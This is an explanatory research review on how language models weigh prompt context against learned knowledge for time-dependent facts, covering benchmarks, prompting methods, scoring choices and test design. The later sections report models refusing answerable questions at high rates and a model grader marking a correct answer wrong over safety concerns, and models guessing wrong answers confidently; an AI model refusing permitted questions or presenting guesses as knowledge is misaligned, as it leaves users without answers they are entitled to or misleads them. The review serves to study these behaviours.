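| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0 | 88.9 | 83.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.2 | 86.2 | 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8 | 60.6 | 63.7 |

Only GPT-OSS-120B accepted false paragraphs more often for changed facts than for stable ones, and the difference was less than three points. If the models had used changeability, they would all have shown a large difference.

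These raw scores include many cases in which the false paragraph contradicted nothing the model had learned. Without a paragraph, the models answered only 34% to 57% of the stable questions correctly. However, Wallat and colleagues found that models followed the paragraph about as often whether or not they could answer the question without it.

A bigger weakness is that some of the supposedly stable facts can change. About 27% of them concern citizenship, political party or religion, so a model isn't obviously wrong to accept a paragraph saying that someone has joined a new party. When the researchers asked a language model to judge the stable facts, it labelled 32% of them changeable.

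They also had a language model read the written reasoning. Between 0% and 1.3% of the reasoning about stable facts used changeability to decide whether to accept the paragraph, compared with 3% to 36% for changed facts. These counts are approximate because the judge's instructions define awareness of the knowledge cutoff as a use of changeability, but one of their worked examples does not count it.

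The researchers then told the models the current date and their knowledge cutoff, and asked them to consider whether the answer would change over time. With true paragraphs about changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B used changeability in its reasoning 60.6% of the time, up from 20.0%, and its score rose from 63.7 to 74.5. GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 51.5 to 71.6. These gains of about 11 and 20 points are substantial, though Wallat and colleagues call them slight.

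The new prompt did not help models reject false paragraphs about stable facts, though. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 57.5% of them, about the same share as before, and GPT-OSS-20B accepted slightly more. The prompt may therefore have made models more likely to accept any paragraph. When Phi-4-mini learned only the dates, it accepted 4.7 points more of the true paragraphs about changed facts and 4.9 points more of the false ones.

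Small and large models seem to fail at different points. In a sample of false paragraphs about stable facts, each model had known half of the answers, so one would expect it to notice a conflict in about half of the cases. Qwen-3-8B noticed one in only 17%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 42%. In 79% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B also considered whether the fact could change, but it used this to decide in only 3.5%.

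### Two studies that reached opposite conclusions

Two studies compared how easily a prompt can override changeable and unchanging facts. DynamicQA (Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) found that changeable facts are harder to override, while MuLan (Fierro and colleagues, 2024) found that they are easier. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results, then tried each study's method on the other's data.

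The two methods measure different things. For DynamicQA, a model answers a question several times without a passage and several times with a Wikipedia passage in which the experimenters have replaced the answer. Software groups answers that have the same meaning, giving $R$ groups without the passage and $U$ groups with it. The "coherent persuasion" score is the average divergence between the word probabilities $p$ of the two sets of groups:

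$$\mathrm{CP}=\frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\mathrm{KL}(p_r,p_u)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that TEMPS uses for dates. A high score means the passage changed the model's output a lot, but not necessarily towards the passage's answer.

MuLan uses facts that the model already gives correctly and with high confidence. The prompt states an altered fact in the form "Imagine that...", then gives the start of a sentence for the model to complete. An update counts as successful if the model completes the sentence with exactly the altered answer. Because the prompt asks the model to imagine the altered fact, a success shows little about how the model would answer if asked for the truth.

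The experiments used Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, for every combination of data and method. Each cell gives the score for unchanging facts, then the score for changeable ones.

| Data | Persuasion score | Successful updates |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA's facts | 6.86, then 6.61 | 44.3%, then 26.6% |
| MuLan's facts | 5.95, then 7.12 | 38.7%, then 52.4% |

By either measure, changeable facts are harder to override in DynamicQA's data and easier to override in MuLan's. Results for the other models were mostly similar, except that the base version of Llama 2 showed almost no difference on DynamicQA's facts under MuLan's method.

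MuLan classes facts as changeable if they are of a kind that can have different answers at different times. DynamicQA uses the same kinds of fact for its changeable and unchanging groups, and separates them by how often people edited each fact on Wikipedia. Some of its questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change. Of its 2,495 supposedly changeable facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, compared with one for the unchanging facts. The extra edit may be a correction or a change of wording.

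How strongly a model remembers a fact may explain both results better than whether the fact can change. In MuLan's data, the models gave changeable facts less accurately and less confidently than unchanging ones. In DynamicQA's data, the models were slightly more confident about the changeable facts. Perhaps a prompt overrides weak memories more easily, but Dey and colleagues did not test this directly.

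They also conclude, on thinner evidence, that the result depends on model size. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the middle one clearly reproduced MuLan's finding: updates succeeded 47.4% of the time for changeable facts and 37.7% for unchanging ones. They count the smallest and largest models as reversals, but those differences were 0.7 and 0.1 points, which are ties.

Calling the DynamicQA tests conflicts is also a problem, because many of the altered passages did not contradict a correct memory. Dey and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat knew only 23.0% of the unchanging facts and 17.7% of the changeable ones. They calculated these figures after correcting an error in DynamicQA's released code, which compared the answers models gave without a passage to the false answers as well as the true ones and so made the models look less knowledgeable than they were.

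### How a wrong date can affect later steps

When a question takes several steps, one wrong date can lead to a wrong answer even if the model carries out each step correctly. Suppose a list in the prompt moves Barack Obama's presidency eight years earlier, to 2001–2009, and the question is who was president before him. The model finds that Obama's term began in 2001, looks for the president whose term ended that year, and answers Bill Clinton instead of George W. Bush.

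Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this time-anchor drift in *M-TRACE*. To study it, they took facts about heads of government, positions, sports teams and marriages from Wikidata and changed their dates. They moved some periods earlier or later, made some longer or shorter, and sometimes swapped dates between facts. The 1,838 multiple-choice questions offer the true answer, the answer that follows from the altered dates, other wrong answers and "I don't know".

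The researchers kept only facts that a model gave consistently at four levels of randomness, so the results mostly concern facts the model had learned. The true answer counts as correct, so a model scores well by keeping to what it learned when the prompt contradicts it.

Their method, M-TRACE, uses GPT-4o in several roles:

1. From memory alone, the model writes a timeline of the relevant facts.
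2. It splits the question into steps.
3. It carries out each step using only the facts in the prompt.
4. After each step, it checks whether the result can be true alongside the timeline, and records any conflict.
5. It answers the question with a report of the conflicts in front of it.

In one example, the prompt gives the dates of the actress Anouk Aimée's marriage to Pierre Barouh as 1958–1959 instead of 1966–1969. With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4o answered that they married in 1958. With M-TRACE, it recalled the real dates, identified the conflict and answered 1966.

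Answering directly, GPT-4o got 62.8% of the questions right and chose the answer based on the altered dates 21.1% of the time. An ordinary chain of thought hardly changed either figure. M-TRACE got 82.6% right and chose the altered answer 5.6% of the time (9.1% according to the paper's text). Without the timeline and the conflict report, M-TRACE still got 74.9% right, so much of the gain came from other parts of the procedure.

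These results don't show that errors spread from step to step, because the drift rate only counts final answers that match the altered dates. If errors grew along a chain of steps, accuracy should be lowest on questions with more steps, but GPT-4o got 85.1% of the complex questions right and 44.7% of the simple ones. Most of the simple questions ask when something happened, so an altered date changes the answer directly. Most of the complex ones ask for the first or last item in a sequence, which often stays the same when one date changes.

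The benchmark also can't show whether M-TRACE is better at choosing between memory and the prompt. The memory is always right and the prompt is always wrong, so a model could do very well by always ignoring the prompt. That strategy would fail on nearly every changed fact in WikiRecentChanges.

### Passages with altered dates and passages about something else

*Context Matters* (Schumacher, Haji and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of prompt for questions drawn from news archives, such as which college's freshmen won the Temple Challenge Cup in 2001. GPT-3.5 wrote a relevant passage for each question, and software created an altered version by replacing every date with a random one. The irrelevant passage came from another question. The table shows raw accuracy for GPT-3.5 and for Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on different kinds of passage.

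| Model | No passage | Relevant | Dates altered | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 24.7 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on relevant passages | 22.6 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on all four kinds of prompt | 25.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 25.2 |

False dates lowered scores surprisingly little, probably because the passage still names the college. A model can copy the name even if the years in the question and passage don't match. A high score on altered passages may therefore mean that the model isn't using the dates at all.

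After training only on relevant passages, Mistral-7B answered almost no questions correctly when given an irrelevant passage, although it could answer 22.6% of them with no passage. It seems to have learned to look for every answer in the prompt. Training on a mixture removed this problem and lowered its score on relevant passages by only about one point. How much a model relies on its prompt therefore depends partly on its training, and can change without any change in the facts the model has learned.

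A year later, Schumacher, Haji and colleagues (2025) tried to get similar results from prompting alone, with a method called RASTeR. The model first judges whether the passage is relevant. It then checks whether the passage's dates are in a sensible order, fit the question, cover a realistic period and agree with what it learned in training. If the passage is irrelevant, the model answers from memory. Otherwise it turns the passage into a list of dated facts, replaces any dates it judges wrong, and answers from the list.

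In their example, the question is which Beatle died first, and the context falsely reports that Paul McCartney died in a car crash in 1966. A model that accepts the report will answer "Paul McCartney", while one that rejects it can answer "John Lennon" from memory.

RASTeR sorted passages fairly well, recognizing 92.6% of relevant passages, 90.1% of irrelevant ones and 77.1% of those with altered dates (72.6% according to the paper's text). But recognizing a bad passage doesn't supply the answer, and when every passage was irrelevant, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on TempReason, TimeQA and MenatQA rose only from 13.7% to 17.1%, perhaps because the model didn't know most of the answers.

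The gain was larger when irrelevant passages surrounded the relevant one. With 20 on each side, RASTeR answered 74% of TimeQA questions correctly, compared with 61% for the next-best prompt.

### Conflicts outside questions about time

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with general knowledge in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They kept only facts that a model could supply without help, then added a passage that contradicted the fact, was unrelated to it, or supplied a second fact that the model needed to combine with it. In the last case, a passage might state that someone called Z-man was born on Earth, and the model must say what shape his birthplace is.

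The instructions told the models to combine the passage with their own knowledge, but they often set that knowledge aside:

- When the passage contradicted the model, most models kept to their own answer less than about 10% of the time. OpenAI's o1 did so more often.
- When the passage was irrelevant, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50.4% of one set of questions, all of them about facts it knew. The figure for o1 was 6.1%.
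- When the passage supplied the missing half of an answer about biology, Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" 62.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% when it had no passage at all.

When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to state what it knew before answering, its rate of "unknown" answers on the irrelevant passages fell to 0.5%, so the model had the knowledge but hadn't used it. These models are from 2024, and o1's results suggest that models with more reasoning training are less prone to the problem. Models also kept their own answers more often when the subject was popular, so questions about famous footballers and presidents may show this effect less than questions about obscure people.

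In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the knowledge the same. They counted a model as believing a fact only if it gave the same answer to several wordings of a question and rejected the alternative. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one attributes them to a dance party.

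The models did five tasks with these passages, including copying the sentence that answers a question, answering only from the passage, and answering only from memory. A later version of the paper adds GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd.

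GPT-5.2 therefore relied on a plausible passage even when the instructions told it not to. This is somewhat reasonable, because the questions come from collections that accept more than one answer, so a plausible passage may be right.

The task of answering only from the passage comes closest to measuring how well a model reads. Every model did worse on this task when the passage contradicted what it had learned, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on ones that agreed with what it had learned. Contradictions had little effect on the copying task, so the models could evidently find the relevant sentence but had more trouble answering from it. This may also be why models struggled with MemoReason's partly replaced documents, where invented facts appeared next to real names.

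This is evidence that models use information in the context less reliably when it contradicts what they learned in training. They did well when the two agreed, so this result doesn't show that they use context unreliably in general.

The same bias can affect the scoring of experiments, because many researchers use a language model to mark answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark 50 answers against a reference and compared its marks with people's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human markers and 0.90 among the human markers. In one case, the passage made the absurd claim that sandpaper and motor oil can treat toothache, and the reference answer was that people can treat toothache at home. A model repeated the passage and reached that answer, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

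## How a test can separate recall, extraction and reasoning

Each of these experiments changes one or two things, such as the form of the facts or whether the names are real. None of them uses the same questions in every setting and also checks which facts the model knows. An experimenter who did both could estimate how much of a low score comes from facts the model doesn't know, how much from failing to find facts in a text, and how much from comparing dates badly.

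### One set of questions, five runs

1. **Probe the facts.** Ask the model, with no text in the prompt, for each fact that a question depends on. For "What team did Messi play for in May 2020?", those are the dates when he joined and left Barcelona. Count the question as "known" only if the model gets all of its facts right.
2. **Ask the question closed-book.**
3. **Ask it in the document setting**, with an article that contains the facts.
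4. **Ask it in the structured-fact setting**, with the same facts as a list.
5. **Ask it with an invented list.** Replace the names and change the dates, so that the right answer changes too.

The probe is the easiest step to get wrong. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly without any context. This suits the paper's aim of studying how systems treat different kinds of context, but it makes closed-book accuracy on known questions 100% by definition. The probe here therefore asks for the separate dates instead.

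The probe should also test each fact in the direction the question requires and allow the model the same amount of reasoning as the question does, since both affect what the model can recall.

A test is more useful if it counts wrong dates separately from replies of "I don't know". If a model recalls that Messi left Barcelona in 2019, a list that gives 2021 creates a knowledge conflict, and the model may do worse with that list than if it had learned nothing about him.

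### A worked example

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and, in the probe, recalls the facts for 400 of them.

| Questions | Closed-book | Listed facts | Listed facts, invented names | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known (400) | 340 (85%) | 368 (92%) | 341 (85%) | |
| Facts not known (600) | 30 (5%) | 512 (85%) | 511 (85%) | |
| All (1,000) | 370 (37%) | 880 (88%) | 852 (85%) | 620 (62%) |

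Let $A_s(Q)$ be the share of a set of questions $Q$ that the model gets right in setting $s$. Accuracy on known facts is the same share calculated only over $K$, the questions whose facts the model knows:

$$A_s(K)=\frac{\text{questions in } K \text{ answered correctly in setting } s}{\text{questions in } K}$$

The extraction loss is the drop from the list to the document, over all questions:

$$\text{extraction loss}=A_{\text{list}}-A_{\text{document}}$$

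The familiarity gap is the drop from the real list to the invented one, over the known questions:

$$\text{familiarity gap}=A_{\text{list}}(K)-A_{\text{invented}}(K)$$

The model answers 88% of questions correctly with the list and 37% from memory, a gap of 51 points. On questions whose facts it knows, the gap is only 7 points, with 92% correct using the list and 85% from memory. The list adds 510 correct answers in total, but 482 of them are on questions whose facts the model did not know. Only the other 28 are evidence of whether the model reasons better over a list than over its own memory.

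The familiarity gap is about 7 points (92% minus 85.25%). It is unrelated to the other 7-point difference, because one compares a list with memory and the other compares two lists.

This model scores 26 points lower with the document than with the list, so it loses far more when it has to find facts in prose than when it has to recall facts it knows.

The document total could also hide support for the claim that models reason less reliably over context. Suppose 280 of the 620 correct answers were on known questions. Accuracy on those questions would be 70%, compared with 85% from memory. The document would then have raised raw accuracy by 25 points while lowering accuracy on known facts by 15 points. For this model, the claim would be false for raw accuracy and for known facts supplied as lists, but true for known facts supplied in articles.

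### What the calculation assumes

The questions whose facts the model knows may be easier than the others. This doesn't bias the comparison between memory and the list, because both scores come from the same 400 questions. But the 7-point difference was measured on subjects that the model knows well, and it might not hold for obscure ones.

Difficulty matters more if the experimenter skips the invented list and estimates the familiarity gap by comparing known questions with unknown ones. In the example, this gives 92% minus 85.3%, again about 7 points. The two estimates agree only because the two groups of questions are equally hard, as shown by the model's score of 85% on the invented versions of both. If it had scored 89% on the invented versions of the known questions, the familiarity gap would be only 3 points, and most of the 7-point difference would come from the known questions being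 easier.

Sample size also matters. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on a 7-point difference is about 4 points either way with 400 known questions. With 100, it is about 9 points, too wide to distinguish the 7-point difference from zero. Many of the experiments on time used 100 to 200 questions per condition before any filtering for known facts.

Part of the list's 7-point advantage on known facts may come from showing the model which clubs are possible answers. An extra run that lists the clubs without their dates would show how much, because the model would still have to recall the dates.

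The extraction loss includes the effect of an article's length and irrelevant statements. Shaier and colleagues tested 15 question-answering systems, some of which scored 99% on standard datasets, and found that adding noise such as random strings lowered accuracy by up to 93%. Most current models are probably much less fragile, but an experimenter can check for this effect by adding irrelevant paragraphs to the list until it is as long as the article. Any remaining loss between the padded list and the article is better evidence of trouble with extraction.

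### Whether the text could support an answer

The 26-point extraction loss also assumes that every document contains the facts. If some don't, the loss partly measures the articles.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that counts a context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. The answer need not be correct, so a text that supports a wrong answer, such as a list with altered dates, can be sufficient. This makes it possible to distinguish a model that misreads a text from one that accurately reads a false text.

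Under this definition, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that all her children were born there. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory texts are also insufficient.

For questions about time, this definition rules out many texts that mention the right answer. "Messi scored for Barcelona in 2018" contains the answer to the question about May 2020, but it doesn't show where he was playing two years later. A search for the word "Barcelona" would still accept it. Joren and colleagues tested two methods on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labelled. Checking whether the correct answer appears in the text matched the human label 81% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with the definition and one worked example, matched it 93% of the time without seeing the correct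 answer.

They then used Gemini to label three common sets of questions. It labelled 55.4% of the texts supplied with one of them, MuSiQue, as insufficient, although those texts come with the benchmark. Even oracle context can be insufficient, since passages that annotators judged useful, as in TEMPO, may not be enough to determine the answer.

To see what this does to the worked example, suppose that 850 of the 1,000 documents are sufficient:

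| Documents | Listed facts | Document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (850) | 748 (88%) | 595 (70%) | 18 points |
| Insufficient (150) | 132 (88%) | 25 (17%) | 71 points |
| All (1,000) | 880 (88%) | 620 (62%) | 26 points |

The extraction loss falls from 26 points to 18. Of the 260 answers lost, 107 are to questions whose articles did not contain enough information to answer them.

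Models can answer correctly from insufficient documents, as they do 25 times in the example. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, but some came from yes-or-no questions, lucky choices between a few options, and texts that filled a gap in the model's knowledge. A correct answer in the document setting therefore doesn't prove that the model extracted anything.

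The test is weak on facts that change. A 2018 article that names the president supports a plausible answer to "Who is president?", so a grader that ignores dates might call it sufficient in 2026. For questions about time, the experimenter should also require that the text cover the period in question. Even then, a grader with 93% accuracy will get some labels wrong, though that accuracy was measured on 115 deliberately difficult cases.

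### How scoring changes the result

So far the example has counted each answer as right or wrong. Experimenters have to decide what counts as right, and their choice can change the gaps.

Word-overlap F1, which TempReason uses, can give a wrong answer more credit than a right one. According to TempReason's list of Messi's clubs, he played for FC Barcelona C in 2003. These are the scores for three possible answers to a question about that year:

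| Answer | Right according to the list? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona C | yes | 100 | 100 |
| Barça C | yes, by a nickname | 0 | 40 |
| FC Barcelona | no, he joined that team later | 0 | 80 |

F1 gives the wrong answer twice the score of the nickname. The model has named one of Messi's teams from the wrong period, which is the kind of error a test of time reasoning should catch. Clubs, parliaments and job titles often share words with their predecessors, so F1 can hide many such errors.

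CoTempQA's accuracy measure uses strict set matching, so a model that names only one of a person's two employers scores 0. An F1 score calculated over the items would give it 67. Suppose a model names one employer from memory but both when given a list. The gap between the two conditions is 100 points under strict matching and 33 under F1. Both measures are valid, but gaps from studies that score differently can't be compared.

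Scoring the dates as well as the answer, as TDBench's time accuracy does, makes a right answer better evidence of reasoning. To avoid penalizing a model that leaves the dates out, an experimenter can ask for the club, start date and end date in separate fields in every setting, then score each field. A right club with wrong dates suggests association or luck. When the dates are right but the club is wrong, the model has probably failed to compare the dates correctly, and this is about the clearest sign of that failure a closed-book test can provide.

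### Refusals and guesses

Scores that treat a refusal as a wrong answer favour models that guess, as GPT-3.5 did on CoTempQA. Current models differ greatly in how often they guess, as results from the closed-book test AA-Omniscience show. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software rather than the histories of people and offices, so its rates are only a rough guide to how often the same models would guess on questions about time.

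Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that not answering is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each response as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). The test then produces three scores:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{guessing rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

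Jackson and colleagues call the middle one the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November article by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest reasoning effort. The results page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives a rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

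These rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. These figures come from an earlier version of the test with different questions, so they aren't comparable with the November ones.

A model can have a high guessing rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

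In the worked example, the model failed 630 closed-book questions. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would have answered about 372 of them wrongly and declined the rest. A model with a 4% guessing rate would have answered about 25 wrongly. Both would have 37% accuracy, but the first would have a net score of about zero and the second about 34.

Refusals can reverse the comparison on known facts. The model missed 60 of the 400 known questions closed-book. If 40 of those were refusals, it got 340 of the 360 questions it answered right. That is 94%, higher than its 92% with the list (assuming it never refused with the list). The list's 7-point advantage would then come entirely from the closed-book refusals. But 94% may overstate the model's recall, since it may have refused the hardest questions.

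Adding text to a prompt also changes how often a model declines to answer. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. We could therefore learn almost nothing about what Gemini knew from a closed-book score of zero.

The simplest remedy is to run each setting twice, once allowing the model to decline and once telling it to always give its best guess. The second run removes the effect of caution but adds some lucky guesses. The net score isn't a complete remedy, because a model that declines every question scores zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues first tested.

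### What each setting can show about reasoning

| Setting | A right answer is evidence that the model can | The right answer might also come from |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, facts known | combine facts that it recalls | a stored answer to the same question, or a guess from the wording, as with the numbered parliaments in TempReason |
| Document, checked for sufficiency | find dated facts in prose and compare them | memory, if the people are real |
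| Retrieval | use what the search system found | memory, or a passage that states the answer outright |
| Structured facts, real names | compare dates that it reads | memory |
| Structured facts, invented names | compare dates that it reads, without stored answers | a match on the surface, such as the only line that contains the year |

Wrong answers are most informative in the last two rows. The prompt contained the facts, so a wrong answer that isn't a refusal or a scoring error means that the model used the facts badly. If the model answers an invented question with the real person's answer, the cause was memory rather than a bad comparison. MemoReason counts these answers in its shortcut rate.

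Supporting the claim that models reason less reliably over context than over their own knowledge requires comparing two scores on the same known questions, so no single row is enough.

### What a near-perfect score on listed facts leaves untested

Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly when given a list of five dated facts. This shows that it can compare a date with a few intervals, so almost all of its errors when given an article instead must come from a difficulty that the list removed.

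The score doesn't measure whether the model can do the same with dates it recalls. GPT-4 often couldn't do this with birth dates unless it wrote them down. The score is also weak evidence of how well the model would handle longer lists, which caused models much more trouble in Test of Time.

Giving a model a prepared list of facts removes most of the difficult inferences about time. Whoever prepared the list has already converted "at the age of 26" into a year, decided that a loan counts as a separate spell at a club, and worked out which of two passages is more recent. TempReason's time-event questions also state the date, so the model doesn't have to infer it from another event.

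Scores close to 100% can also hide differences between models. If two models both score 99% with real names, one may be using memory while the other is not. The invented list might reveal a familiarity gap, and harder lists, with more overlapping intervals or with months as well as years, would separate the models again.

The usual scoring rewards a model for trusting the list completely. If an experimenter asks about 2024 and takes the correct answers from TempReason's outdated list, a model is marked right for saying Messi plays in Paris and wrong for saying Miami, where he actually played that year.
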